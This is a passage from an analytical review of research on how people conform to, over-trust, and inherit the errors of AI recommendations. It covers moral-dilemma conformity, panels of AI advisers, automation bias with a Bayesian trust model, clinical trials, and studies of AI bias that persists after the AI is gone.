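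Informational influence can occur without internalisation, although the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* comes close to equating the two when it describes informational influence as producing "real, long-lasting changes in beliefs". Suppose someone chooses an investment because a model recommended it and the model is usually right. She is under no social pressure, has taken the recommendation as evidence, and would give the same answer in private. But if she never considered why the investment was good, she may have little to carry over when she chooses the next one alone.

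### How a machine could exert pressure

Deutsch and Gerard briefly considered machines. They wrote that a trusted measuring instrument might well influence someone if it contradicted her judgment of which line was longer. But an instrument doesn't disapprove of people who disagree with it, and Deutsch and Gerard thought its effect could "hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense."

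Because language models converse, people may treat them somewhat like people. According to the "computers are social actors" research programme, people apply social rules to computers out of habit. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, review earlier experiments that partly support this idea. In simple perceptual tasks, people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans, but normative influence could increase when robots looked or behaved more like people. A name, a face or a friendly tone might therefore make a model's recommendation harder to reject.

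Pressure can also come from the people around the model. The students who told Asch they had gone along to avoid spoiling his results were trying to please the experimenter. Participants in a study of AI advice may similarly assume that the researchers built the tool and want them to use it. At work, an employee may worry that overriding the model will make her look incompetent, especially if the model turns out to be right. Deutsch and Gerard counted people's expectations of themselves as a source of normative influence, so she may feel this pressure even when nobody else will know.

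If the pressure to accept a recommendation comes from other people, making the model seem less human may not reduce it. A better test would vary whether an employer or researcher can see when someone rejects the recommendation. If people accept it less often when unobserved, they were probably complying with the observer rather than the model.

Agreement among several models could pressure a person to conform by making them feel outnumbered. But agreement is also evidence that the models are right, so it is hard to separate the two effects in a study of several models, as it was in Asch's experiments on group size.

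### Moral dilemmas with people or a machine

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, directly compared a human majority with an AI. They randomly assigned 165 people to a control group or one of three experimental groups, of about 41 each. Everyone judged 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Before judging 12 of them, the experimental groups heard answers that the researchers had chosen to go against the usual view.

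In the human group, six of the researchers' helpers gave answers on a video call. In the AI groups, participants believed they were hearing an autonomous AI system, but no language model was involved, and a helper played recorded messages in a robotic voice. In one AI group, the messages gave only an answer, and in the other they added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Participants in all three groups said their own answer aloud and then wrote one on an individual form.

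Venerina and colleagues define a conformity rate, the share of the 12 dilemmas on which a participant gave the scripted answer, but don't report it. Instead, they report the average distance between participants' answers and "predicted" ones, and treat a smaller distance as more conformity. The averages were 1.12 in the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The two AI groups differed significantly. The researchers found no significant difference between the human group and the AI group with reasons, and they interpret this as equal influence.

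The numbers may not show this. Venerina and colleagues say they derived the predicted answers from the control group, but also that they wrote the script to oppose the control group's answers. If they measured distance from the control group's answers, a smaller distance would mean less conformity, and the ranking would be reversed. Their conclusion makes sense only if "predicted" refers to the scripted answers. They also give no comparable figure for the control group, so readers can't tell whether the AI without reasons had any influence.

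Even on their reading, the study doesn't establish that reasons made the AI as influential as a human majority. Those two groups differed by 0.106 with a standard error of 0.150, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.40, which includes differences larger than the 0.33 between the two AI groups.

In the human group, 56.15% of spoken answers differed from what the participant wrote, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. People apparently said things they didn't believe in front of other people, but hardly ever in front of an AI. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

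Questionnaires about mood and mental effort showed no significant differences between the groups. This is weak evidence that the AI exerted no pressure, because the human group's scores didn't differ significantly either, despite all the answers its members took back in writing. Venerina and colleagues say that people who heard the AI's reasons were more satisfied with their answers, but they describe no measure of satisfaction and give no figures.

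Venerina and colleagues' boldest claim is that the AI's reasons changed people's moral views and that the change may last. They argue that participants who heard these reasons must have meant what they said, because they wrote the same thing. But a person who ignored the AI would also write what she had said. The group that heard no reasons had even fewer mismatches between what people said and wrote, and the researchers believe this group simply followed its own opinions. A match therefore shows only that someone wasn't hiding her view. The study didn't record initial choices, which could have shown whether her view had changed.

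The study also did not test whether any change lasted. Participants wrote their answers during the session, on the dilemmas they had just discussed, and did not go on to answer new dilemmas unaided.

The one-sentence philosophical reasons may also have persuaded people that the AI was competent, without persuading them that it was right about the bridge. In interviews, people who heard only answers tended to dismiss the AI as undertrained, while those who heard reasons described it as having moral principles built in. That could help explain why *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that advice did not need reasons to have an effect. People already know ChatGPT, but they need some evidence that an unfamiliar robotic voice is competent.

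### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba studied what happens when people get advice from several AIs. Their 348 participants, recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each did one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants made an initial choice, read the advice and made a final choice. In the main study, the advice came from one, three or five AIs.

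The advice came from decision trees, simple models that classify a case through a series of questions. GPT-4o put the reasons for their classifications into words. Each tree was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

In two of the tasks, people made better final choices with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. Predictions about reoffending didn't improve significantly, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. The number of advisers had little effect on how often people changed their minds, but this varied widely with how much the advisers agreed. The table gives the average switch fraction, counting only switches to the majority's answer.

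| Task | One adviser | Three advisers | Five advisers | Five, all agreeing | Five, one dissenting | Five, split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Reoffending | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Dating | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

In the reoffending and dating tasks, participants switched significantly less often when a single adviser dissented, much as in Asch's experiments. But Tsuchiya and Baba took the level of agreement from the trees' outputs rather than assigning it at random, and trees tend to agree on clear cases. Participants who had misjudged a clear case might have switched because they saw their mistake when they looked again. To isolate the effect of the dissenter, an experimenter would show the same case to everyone and vary only how many advisers disagreed.

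Unanimous panels could also mislead people. When three advisers all gave the wrong income prediction, participants who had started with the right one kept it only 21% of the time. When the panel was split and its majority was wrong, they kept it 60% of the time. The other tasks showed the same pattern.

Participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.10 and 1.59 on a scale from 0 to 6 and no significant differences by panel size. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, the reoffending task with five advisers. People who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves switched significantly more in two of the nine. About one of these 18 tests should reach significance by chance, so three significant results are weak evidence.

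Participants' comments suggest that they responded to the advice differently. One wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along," while another described treating the advice as a vote. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that participants were partly conforming and partly combining evidence. That is reasonable, but the study can't show how much they did of each.

A second study, with 88 new participants, gave three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style. Accuracy, the switch fraction and average reported pressure did not differ significantly from those with the earlier panels of three. In the income task, participants who felt more pressure switched more often, and one complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy". Faces and names alone seem to add little normative pressure, at least for anonymous workers who read an adviser's text and can't reply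 to it.

### How much evidence agreement provides

One of Tsuchiya and Baba's arguments for social conformity is that accuracy didn't keep rising as panels grew, as it should have if people were simply taking a majority vote. The argument holds only if extra advisers add evidence. If advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 78% of the time in a panel of three and 84% in a panel of five. But if they always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time at any panel size.

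The same assumption determines how much confidence a person should have in advisers' unanimous answer. The table shows the probability that a unanimous answer to a two-option question is right. In the middle column, the advisers answer independently in half the cases, and in the other half they all repeat a single answer that is right 70% of the time.

| Advisers who all agree | Independent errors | Errors shared in half of cases | Errors always shared |
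|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 70% |

In the middle column, five agreeing advisers are slightly weaker evidence than three. Five independent advisers rarely all agree, so a unanimous panel of five is more likely to be repeating one answer than agreeing independently. A person who treats the five as independent would be 99% confident in a recommendation that is wrong about a quarter of the time.

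The trees in Tsuchiya and Baba's study were trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors. Language models can share errors for similar reasons. Different companies train their models on overlapping text, and a falsehood common in that text can end up in all the models. A misleading detail in the user's question can also lead several models to the same mistake. Five advisers can even be one model answering under five names. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that copying AIs in this way could create an "artificial majority" far more easily than anyone could assemble a human one.

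To judge how far to trust a unanimous recommendation, a person would need to know how often the models are wrong together on that kind of question. Even someone who suspects, with good reason, that the models share an error may still follow them. Many of the students who went along with Asch's majority suspected that the others were copying the first speaker or had fallen for the same optical illusion, but gave the wrong answer anyway.

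## Automation bias and the growth of trust over a run of recommendations

A person who feels no pressure to agree with a model may still accept its recommendation to save herself the work of checking it. This is automation bias, and it can grow over a run of decisions. Each recommendation that turns out well gives her a reason to check the next one less carefully, which makes her less likely to notice when the model is wrong.

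### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines a clinician's error of commission more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it.

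Suppose a doctor asks a model to review a patient's prescriptions. The model recommends doubling one dose, which is dangerous because the patient has weak kidneys, and it overlooks a harmful interaction between two other drugs. The doctor makes an error of commission if she doubles the dose with the kidney results in front of her, and an error of omission if she skips her usual check for interactions because the model mentioned none.

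Omissions are harder to study because the switch fraction and the weight of advice both compare a person's choice with a recommendation, and in an omission there is no recommendation. A researcher needs cases where the model doesn't mention something that people should find. She also needs a control group that does the same cases without the model, because people miss things on their own too. Conversation may make omissions more likely, since people can easily mistake several fluent paragraphs about a patient's drugs for a complete review.

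People can also wrongly reject a correct recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. Researchers call rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment "algorithm aversion". To tell whether people rely on a model too much, researchers therefore have to record how they respond to its correct recommendations as well as its wrong ones.

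### Why people stop checking

Some skipped checks are sensible. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and always reveals an error, while accepting a wrong recommendation costs 30 minutes of repairs later. Checking is worthwhile if

probability of error × 30 minutes > 3 minutes

which means that a person should check if she thinks the model is wrong more than 10% of the time. If she thinks it is wrong less often, she saves time by accepting its recommendations unchecked.

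Checking is also how she finds out how often the model is wrong. Once she stops, she can't easily discover that she underestimated its error rate, or that the model has become worse since. Even if her decision to stop checking was reasonable at the time, she may stick to it when it no longer is.

She may also keep checking but pay less attention. She opens the kidney results, expects them to be fine and misses the one abnormal value. Van Zyl reports that automation bias is more common under time pressure and can also affect highly experienced practitioners.

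### How trust builds up

Trust in this setting can be treated as a person's estimate of how likely the next recommendation is to be right. Imagine that she starts with no idea how accurate the model is and considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Her first estimate is 50%, and after that she should follow this rule:

estimated accuracy = (correct recommendations + 1) / (all recommendations + 2)

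One correct recommendation raises her estimate to 67%, three raise it to 80%, and ten raise it to 92%. Most of the increase comes early, so a short run of successes produces a good deal of trust.

The person in the previous example would stop checking after nine correct recommendations, when her estimate of the error rate falls to 1/11, or 9%. If the model is actually wrong 20% of the time, its first nine recommendations would all be correct for about 13% of users (0.8^9). Those users would stop checking at that point, although the model makes enough errors to justify checking every time.

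How trust changes after this depends on feedback. Suppose the model gets the first 10 recommendations right and then 12 of the next 40 wrong, for an overall accuracy of 76%. The table shows what four people would believe at the end if they all knew that the first 10 were correct.

| What she learns about the next 40 | Counted as right | Counted as wrong | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each one was right | 38 | 12 | 39/52 = 75% |
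| About half of the errors, and she assumes the rest were right | 44 | 6 | 45/52 = 87% |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 11/12 = 92% |
| Nothing, but she assumes they were all right | 50 | 0 | 51/52 = 98% |

Without feedback, the 12 errors don't lower her trust. The person in the last row ends up trusting the model more, because she treats her own agreement with it as confirmation. A language model could encourage this by giving convincing reasons for its wrong answers.

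Lee, Woo and colleagues give an example of clear feedback in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*. A manager values a company at $300 million, an AI suggests $320 million, and she settles on $315 million. She has reason to trust the AI more next time if the company later sells for $316 million, and less if it sells for $305 million. Many decisions never produce feedback this clear. A doctor may not hear from the patient again, and an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

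Lee and colleagues also proposed that people's initial estimates would move closer to the AI's as they gained experience with it. If this happens, the usual measures will not capture some of the model's influence. Someone who has learned to anticipate the model's recommendations will disagree with them less often before seeing them, so the switch fraction will cover fewer and fewer of that person's decisions.

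People don't follow the formula exactly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. An error that people notice may therefore lower their trust more than the formula predicts, but this can't protect them from errors they don't notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The formula also predicts this, because people trust a system more when it rarely makes visible mistakes.

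### Errors after a run of correct advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The AI was simulated and was not a language model. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), reports that the radiologists became much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

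This design shows how people treat errors once they have had reason to trust the system. It doesn't show that the ten correct suggestions caused them to accept those errors, because every radiologist saw the correct suggestions first. Testing for that effect would require a comparison group that saw errors from the start.

The opening run was also misleading. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 mammograms, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. Anyone who took the first ten suggestions as a fair sample would have been justified in expecting high accuracy, much like the participants whom Rastogi and colleagues told that their AI was 85% accurate. But the radiologists could still look at the images, so their trust doesn't fully excuse the errors they accepted. Misleading first impressions are also common outside the laboratory, because people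 often try a new tool on easy questions first.

The gap in accuracy between people given correct advice and people given wrong advice includes both the benefit of the correct advice and the harm of the wrong advice. A study can separate the two only if it also tests people without advice. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz either alone or while chatting with a persuader. People alone were right 70.2% of the time. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, they were right 82.4% of the time if it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% if it argued for the wrong one. Of that 27.3-point gap, 15.1 points are the harm from wrong arguments and 12.2 are the benefit of correct ones.

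A randomised trial published in 2025 gave physicians erroneous advice from a language model. According to Sánchez, the advice misled them even though they had training in AI literacy, so knowing that models make mistakes is apparently not enough to catch a particular mistake. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

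In another trial, physicians seem to have relied on the model too little. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the physicians had tended to accept whatever the model produced, their scores should have been much closer to its own. Giving people an accurate model therefore does not always lead to automation bias.

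### When disagreeing takes extra work

If people accept recommendations to save effort, they should accept more of them when rejecting one takes longer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 participants. Each participant read ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had correctly extracted a figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves, imitating the mistakes that language models make on this task. Some participants only had to mark a wrong suggestion as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value.

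Participants who had to enter a value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as expected from automation bias, but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference was not significant in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

These results are hard to explain if participants simply stopped checking. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have been right 43% of the time. If participants had accepted a random share of the suggestions unchecked, their accuracy should have fallen towards that figure. Perhaps having to find a replacement value made some of them realise that the suggestion was right.

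Participants may also have skipped the checks they were bad at. For one table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants got it right. Accepting the figure without checking it would have led to more correct answers.

Knowledge also affected which errors participants caught. They caught 82% of numbers with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of numbers that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, and more attention might not have helped with those. Participants who accept an error they have no good basis for rejecting are not overrelying on the AI in the sense used here. The study had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

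A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. But more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong, which favoured sceptical participants, so making people more sceptical would not necessarily improve their work. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same sceptics might have done worse than the other participants.

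The researchers also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this didn't improve accuracy. Participants may already have been trying their best, but the prize was small and most people had no chance of winning it.

### Cadets and the general public

Training might also affect how readily people accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect.

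The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These estimates still leave out some of the AI's potential influence, because participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it.

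This problem is more serious for the study's other main result. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. They say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant's initial choice. But the public's results cover 1,592 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (about 702 × 5 × 0.45, or 1,580), so the analysis seems to include all of those rounds. If so, a participant who was right from the start, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected its advice.

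The comparison between cadets and the public has a different weakness, which is that the two groups differed in skill. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about the same as guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the AI's, so the public may have switched more often because they sensibly doubted themselves, not because they trusted machines too much. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

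Whether the advice came from a machine or a person also made little difference. Counting all switches, the public changed their answer in 12.1% of cases with an AI adviser and 11.1% with a human one. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was significant, which suggests that much of what the study calls automation bias is a willingness to follow any adviser.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Relying on such a description is reasonable when nothing else indicates how reliable the adviser is. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI, were more often men, and took part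 in 2025, three years after the public.

This experiment could detect only errors of commission. In rounds without a recommendation, participants made one choice and moved on, so the experiment could not show whether the lack of a recommendation had kept them from acting.

### Early errors and late errors

If first impressions determine how much people trust a model, seeing it make errors early should make them more careful later. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) that supports this. People relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

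Beck and colleagues found no such effect in their own test. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. On the next seven tables, the two groups were about equally accurate and accepted about the same number of wrong suggestions.

With a uniform prior, these openings should have had very different effects. Three correct suggestions would raise estimated accuracy to 80%, and three wrong ones would lower it to 20%. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have started with firm opinions about AI, which the formula can represent. Someone whose earlier experience is equivalent to 16 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones starts with an estimate of 80%. Three more correct ones raise it only to 83%, and three wrong ones lower it only to 70%.

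Their other explanation is that participants examined each table from scratch. If people check everything, their trust in the system has little effect on their decisions. A third possibility is that some participants missed the early errors. Nobody told them whether the first three suggestions were right, so anyone who accepted the wrong ones had no reason to lose trust.

Liu and colleagues' quiz gave people a better chance to notice errors. It had ten questions with two possible answers each. On each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. The researchers warned quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

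Across all questions, people chose the answer Claude argued for in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Some of these choices needed no persuasion, since people answering alone were right on about 70% of questions and wrong on about 30%. On the first question, Claude's rate was about 13 points higher than the human rate. It then fell by about 1.0 point per question while the human rate stayed level, so by the tenth question the gap was about 4 points. In a second study, the rate for the language model DeepSeek v3 fell by about 0.8 points per question.

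Most of the decline came when the models argued for wrong answers. Agreement with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with a non-significant 0.45 when it argued for the correct one. DeepSeek's results were similar. People may have become better at recognising bad arguments. They may also have trusted the model less in general, which would show up mainly on wrong answers because their own knowledge still led them to agree when the model argued for the correct answer.

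Liu and colleagues found further evidence that noticed errors reduce trust. They looked for occasions when the model argued for a wrong answer but the person remained at least 80% confident in the correct one. After such an occasion, people's rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and with DeepSeek from 67.0% to 57.4%. Agreement with human persuaders barely changed.

Differences in knowledge don't seem to explain the drop in agreement after people caught a wrong argument from a model. People who know more are more likely to catch a wrong argument and might have agreed less on later questions anyway, but that should have produced a similar drop with human persuaders. It is less clear why people who caught a human's wrong argument did not show a similar drop. The models' messages were more repetitive in style, which may have made them easier to recognise as attempts to persuade.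 All of these analyses of change over time were exploratory, so the researchers had not committed to them in advance.

The quiz is a favourable setting for learning to distrust a model. About half of the model's arguments were for wrong answers, the researchers had warned people to expect this, and people could partly answer many of the questions themselves. If a model were wrong only once in twenty questions, on subjects the user doesn't know well, she would have far fewer chances to catch an error, and her trust could keep growing.

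### A hospital trial that found no shift

The studies described so far planted errors or assigned a persuader to mislead. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for automation bias in ordinary hospital work. The chatbot, PreA, interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients in western China to use PreA alone, use it with staff help, or not use it.

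Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on a PreA report. Their consultations with patients who had used PreA alone lasted 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. To see whether the reports had influenced the doctors' decisions, Tao and colleagues took a sample of 876 clinical notes and trained a program to tell which came from patients who had used PreA, but it did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments, and they call the result "compelling evidence" that doctors were not directly adopting the model's content.

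The program scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct. The sample had 576 notes from patients who used PreA and 300 from patients who didn't. With those proportions, tossing a coin for each note would also give an F1 of about 0.57, so the program apparently learned nothing useful.

This result is evidence against large, consistent changes, such as doctors copying the model's phrases into their notes or ordering many more tests. Copying was already unlikely because the researchers had the doctors read the reports on patients' phones to prevent it.

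The result doesn't rule out occasional harmful deference. Suppose the model's diagnosis was wrong for 5% of patients and doctors accepted half of those errors. About 14 of the 576 PreA notes (2.5%) would then contain a wrong diagnosis from the model. The researchers tested the program on a third of the notes, which would include about five of the 14. No program could reliably detect so few, but the errors could matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

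It also cannot show what happened when the model was right. The model's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the others the doctor had left that part of the notes blank. A doctor who accepted a correct diagnosis without thinking would write much the same note as one who worked it out herself. The doctors did say they used the suggestions. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for making decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

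The comparison could also have missed a change because the same doctors treated patients in all three groups. If reading PreA's reports changed what a doctor looked for, she might have looked for the same things in patients without a report. The notes in all groups would then have changed together, and comparing them would have shown no difference.

Consultations may have been shorter because doctors skipped questions that the chatbot had already asked, which is the purpose of the tool. Doctors may also have skipped questions that it should have asked but didn't, which would be errors of omission. A missing question is hard to detect because notes are often incomplete. Planting errors in real patients' reports would be unethical, but researchers could ask independent experts to find cases where the model had made a mistake on its own, and then check whether the doctor had caught it.

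## What remains after the recommendations stop

If reading PreA's reports changed how doctors treated their other patients, this carry-over could help or harm those patients, depending on what the doctors had learned. People's unaided choices can resemble a model's earlier recommendations for several reasons, so the resemblance doesn't show what they learned.

### Five routes to a later choice

Suppose a teacher spends a month marking essays with a language model that suggests a grade for each one, and then marks alone. If she gets an essay she has already marked, she may remember that the model suggested a B and give it a B again. Or she may remember only her own grade and repeat it to avoid contradicting herself.

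The other routes also affect essays she has never seen. She may have noticed that the model takes marks off for a missing thesis, and now do the same. Her preferences may have shifted toward clear structure and away from originality. After a month of skimming essays to confirm a grade, she may have become worse at reading them closely.

| Route | Same item again | New item of the same kind | After a delay |
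|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the recommended answer | Repeats the recommendation | No effect | Fades with memory |
| Staying consistent with her own accepted choice | Repeats the recommendation, but only where she accepted it | Little effect | Fades once she forgets her choice |
| Learning the model's rule | Follows the rule | Follows the rule, including its mistakes | Lasts until feedback or disuse weakens it |
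| Changed preferences | Favours what she now values | The same, perhaps in other kinds of decision too | Lasts if her values changed, fades if the model only brought them to mind |
| Lost practice | More errors, in no particular direction | More errors, in no particular direction | Worsens with disuse, improves with practice |

A test that repeats old items can't distinguish between the first four routes. New items largely rule out the first two. The direction of the errors helps identify the last. A teacher who is out of practice will grade some essays too high and others too low, while one who has learned a bad rule will make the mistakes the rule predicts.

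When people do worse after losing an AI, as they did in the reading-comprehension experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, they may have lost skill through lack of practice, or they may still have the skill but no longer want to make the effort.

### Mistakes that outlast the adviser

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes once it is gone. They believed that nobody had tested this before. The AI was simulated and wasn't a language model. Participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. If most of the cells were dark, the right answer was "positive". (For half of the participants, the labels were the other way round.)

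The AI's label appeared above each image. It was correct except on images with 40% dark cells, which the AI always labelled "positive". In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 images, including ten of these. Students who saw the AI's labels got an average of 2.21 of the ten wrong, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone.

The second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 images that everyone classified without the AI. Five of these were a new kind, with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. The table gives the error rates in this unaided phase.

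| Dark cells in the image | Earlier had the AI | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 0% |
| 40% (AI had always been wrong) | 18% | 5% |
| 60% | 2% | 3% |

Once the labels were gone, people who had used the AI still made its mistake, though less often than the 35% of the time they made it when they could see the labels. They could not have been remembering answers to particular images, because the cells were arranged at random and no two images were the same.

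Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new criterion from the AI. The error rates favour the second explanation. An image with 60% dark cells is as hard to judge as one with 40%, so inattentive people should have made mistakes on both. But the group that had used the AI made nine times as many mistakes on the kind the AI had got wrong.

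The evenly split images gave a similar result. Anyone who has come to regard 40% dark cells as "positive" should also regard 50% as positive. The group that had used the AI gave the answer matching the AI's bias on an average of 2.91 of the five images, compared with 2.15 for the other group. These averages were 0.37 standard deviations apart (d = 0.37).

The errors were also concentrated among some participants. If everyone had the same 18% chance of misjudging each of the five images with 40% dark cells, the standard deviation of individual error rates would have been about 0.17, but it was 0.31. Apparently, some participants adopted the AI's criterion and many others didn't adopt it at all.

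Consistency remains a possible explanation. Someone who had called ten such images "positive" might have kept doing so to avoid contradicting herself, and might have extended the label to similar images. A group that watched the AI's labels without making any choices could have helped test this, because its members would have had no earlier choices to stay consistent with.

In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, in either order. Those who started with it misjudged 37% of the critical images while they had it and 33% afterwards. Those who started alone misjudged 7%, then 37% with the AI, so practising alone first did not visibly protect them. On the evenly split images, the difference between the groups' unaided answers was larger than before (d = 0.61).

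The error fell by about half in one of the two experiments and hardly at all in the other. The AI in the third experiment was wrong on 10 of 40 images instead of 10 of 60, which may have made its criterion easier to pick up, but the researchers didn't test this. In that experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI make mistakes, but noticing doesn't seem to have been enough to prevent carry-over.

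Vicente and Matute also write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments don't show this because the unaided phase immediately followed the aided one.

### Warning people about the AI

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes later experiments with the same task, in which some participants were told how reliable the AI was. In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 17%. The table shows how often each group misjudged the images with 40% dark cells.

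| What participants read | With the AI | Afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" (52 people) | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy (59 people) | 29% | 19% |

The groups fall in the order the researchers predicted, but the evidence that the warning reduced carry-over is weak. The groups didn't differ significantly in the unaided phase. The only significant pairwise difference was between the first and last groups in the table, in the second half of the aided phase. On the evenly split images, the three groups gave the biased answer 45%, 46% and 54% of the time, and those differences weren't significant either.

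In each group, the unaided error rate was between half and two-thirds of the aided rate. If the warning worked, it probably did so by making people accept fewer wrong labels. There is no sign that it helped them unlearn a criterion they had already picked up.

Afterwards, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group that had read nothing about the AI's accuracy came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, but its members made the most mistakes. To know which recommendations to reject, participants had to notice that the AI's errors all occurred on one kind of image.

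Vicente and Matute report that a general warning about AI errors and biases reduced the carry-over in a second experiment with 198 people. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout. People who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than this group.

Unexpectedly, participants in the first experiment also made more errors when the AI mistook healthy tissue for diseased tissue than when it missed a disease. The next two experiments tested this difference directly and found no significant effect.

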